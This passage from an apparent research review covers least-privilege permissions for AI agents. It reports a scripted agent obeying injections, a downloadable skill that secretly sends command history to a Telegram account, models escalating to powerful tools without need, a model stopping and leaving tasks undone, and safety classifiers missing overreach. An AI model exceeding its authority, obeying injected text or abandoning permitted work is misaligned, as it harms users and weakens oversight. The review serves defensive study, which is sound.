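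Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is evidence for letting an agent work longer without interruption, which doesn't require giving it more permissions. Missing permissions do still hold agents up, however. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it did so to request credentials or access it lacked.

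### Permissions for one purpose

An agent that can stop to ask for permissions doesn't need them all at the start. In the television errand, the assistant could begin with permission only to read order emails and public web pages. When it finds the lower price, it requests permission to send the store one message about that order, and shows the customer the text. Once she approves, the runtime sends the message and cancels the permission. If the clerk asks for a receipt, the assistant requests permission to attach that one file. When the refund arrives, or after a week, the runtime withdraws any remaining permissions.

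Each permission names an operation, a resource, a number of uses and an expiry time, and a monitor can enforce all four. The permission's purpose is harder to enforce, because a message about the television and a message that leaks the customer's medical history can have the same recipient and come from the same tool. Approving the exact text, as in the section on fixed plans, lets software check the purpose by comparing the message with the approved version.

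Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, automate part of this by hiding tools until the agent needs them. Each tool $i$ has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level $\rho_i$ and a set of authorisations $\alpha_i$. At every step, ordinary code finds the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts $s$ to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools. If $F$ is the set of tools that could come next in that sequence, the model sees only

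$$\{\, i \in F : \rho_i = \text{low} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_i \subseteq s \,\}.$$

If an email task requires sending a reply, the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarise an email, the tool never appears.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, using a scripted agent that obeyed every injection whose tool was visible to it. With all the tools visible, the agent had access to 26 risky ones at each step, and every injection succeeded. Their method reduced that to 0.18 on average. No injection succeeded, and the agent still completed every task. Hiding tools only by whether the task needed them, without checking authorisation, let 25% of injections succeed. Tests with seven language models gave the same rates, 25% when tools were hidden by need alone and 0% with the full method.

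The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the runtime has withheld. The more informative result is that the tasks remained possible, though this depended on the settings. When the penalty for risk was too small, the software built its plans on dangerous shortcuts and then blocked them, so half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed. The defence also fails if the text of an email can create an authorisation, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once that tool is properly authorised. Most importantly for unlisted actions, the researchers wrote a contract for every tool beforehand, and an unfamiliar store's chat window has no such contract.

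### Restricting a function or removing it

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why deleting an agent's excess abilities can backfire. It studies *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. One skill, meant to chart a user's working sessions, also contained instructions to collect the machine's command history and send it to an outside Telegram account. In other cases, whether an action is excessive depends on the request. A skill that analyses a code project may properly send out its report if the user asked for that, but not if the user wanted a local summary.

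SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions, generates user requests from the graph, and replays each request with a suspicious action removed. It classifies the action as over-privileged for that request if the user didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it.

Rewriting 95 over-privileged skills cut the number of excessive actions that test requests triggered from 279 to 31, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When the researchers removed the same actions instead, only 144 of those tasks worked. Many permissions that were excessive for one request were therefore necessary for another.

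The 31 remaining actions occurred partly because agents overlooked the new restrictions among a skill's other instructions. SkillScope had also failed to detect 10 excessive actions in the hand-labelled sample. A runtime that enforced the same conditions outside the model would prevent agents from overlooking them, but it would not catch actions that SkillScope had missed. Many public skills need some such check. SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312, and a manual audit suggested that about 94% of those flags were correct.

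### Agents that take more authority than they need

On-demand permissions work badly if the agent asks for more than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* gives agents six tools that can each do the task, and makes the first call to each narrow tool fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of 544 scenarios. In 13 scenarios it chose a powerful tool after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed.

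Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce excessive tool use. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training directly on tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the same scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They added a label to each tool's description that gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In another condition, they also instructed the agent to prefer minimal privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table shows five of the eight models they tested. An early escalation means using a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones, and a safe completion means finishing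 the task without any powerful tool.

| Model | Early escalation: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe completion: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
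| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the escalation. Qwen3.5 escalated early 19.3 points less often, but it escalated after trying all three narrow tools 15.1 points more often. Those later escalations were also unnecessary, because every narrow tool works on the second call. Adding the instruction to the labels increased safe completions, but GPT-5.2 (68.9%) and Claude (30.0%) did better with the instruction alone. Claude scored low because it usually tried each narrow tool once, reported the errors and stopped rather than escalating, which is safe but leaves the job undone.

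A runtime could relieve much of this pressure by retrying after temporary errors before reporting them to the model. It could also block requests for wider permission until the narrow operation has failed for a reason that wider permission would fix, so a lost connection wouldn't count.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on tasks in which it ran real commands in a controlled environment. Safe success rose from 64.4% to 98.5% over 2,896 runs, and the share of runs in which the model exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training attempts; on a smaller test, the other two reached about 86% safe success. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

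### What on-demand permissions cost

If each errand needs three approvals, ten errands a day produce 30 prompts that someone has to answer. Claude Code users approved about 93% of their prompts. Software can handle the routine ones. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says its allowlists and sandbox already cover many commands, so a classifier needs to review only a small share of actions. But classifiers also make mistakes. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that its classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overreached, and an outside test in which the miss rate was as high as 81%.

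The customer could instead approve up to three messages to the store in advance. This saves two prompts, but the customer loses the protection of approving the exact text. This is probably worthwhile if the assistant has read nothing sensitive for this errand.

Permissions also accumulate. If an agent receives $\lambda$ new permissions a day and each lasts $W$ days, it holds $\lambda W$ at a time on average. At three a day, it holds three if each expires after a day and 270 if each lasts 90 days. Those 270 form 36,315 pairs, and any pair might be a dangerous combination, such as permission to read medical email and permission to write to a store. Short expiry times keep the number down, but the agent has to ask for permission more often.

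Typed operations also cost money to build. Suppose a programmer charges \$1,000 to write and test a price-match operation, and it saves \$2 of supervision on each claim. It pays for itself after 500 claims. A national chain might receive that many in a day, but a small shop might never reach that number. Agents can draft operations cheaply in a sandbox, but someone still has to check what the operations permit. For rare tasks, a person will often have to supervise the agent's clicks or do the last step.

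### Fast physical control

No approval process is fast enough for a robot hand that has to correct its grip several times a second. Even without approvals, a language model is too slow, because it takes seconds to respond. One solution is an integrated agent (Sainburg and Weinreb's term), which learns both reasoning and control from the consequences of its actions. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead separates reasoning from control. A reasoning agent watches the robot and sends its conclusions to a *motor policy*, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements.

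The agent can correct what the robot is doing or how it moves. If the robot is fetching cream cheese when the user wanted milk, the agent rewrites the instruction, and the robot retraces its movements before starting again. If a fault keeps pushing the hand to the left, the agent compares the commanded movements with the actual ones and sends feedback such as "push right, slightly".

The motor policy had to learn what such feedback meant. When the researchers only added corrections to the ordinary instruction, success under one kind of fault fell from 42% to 16%. So they trained the part of the policy that produces movements on examples where the same situation required different movements depending on the feedback, which meant it couldn't succeed by ignoring the feedback. The table shows results on LIBERO, a set of simulated single-arm tasks, when a fault added an unknown push to every command.

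| System | Success, constant push | Success, random push | Median time per success | Input tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor policy alone | 9% | 42% | 11 s | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 78% | 84% | 2.1 min | 1.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 53% | 58% | 2.3 min | 759,000 |
| RoboThink with Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 84% | 55 s | 8,000 |

On 50 simulated tasks with two arms, RoboThink raised success from 12% to 74% under a constant push and from 31% to 56% under a push of random size. Even the random push stayed the same throughout each episode, so one conclusion about it remained useful for many movements. The researchers kept the test tasks out of the feedback training, but the motor policy had already seen demonstrations of them.

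The robot stood still for about eight seconds each time it consulted the agent, which would be too slow to catch a falling cup. The experiments also measured success rather than safety. The feedback about movement follows a fixed template, but the agent can write any instruction, and the motor policy may be able to carry out a harmful one. A hard limit on speed or force would have to be built into the controller beneath the policy, where neither model could change it.
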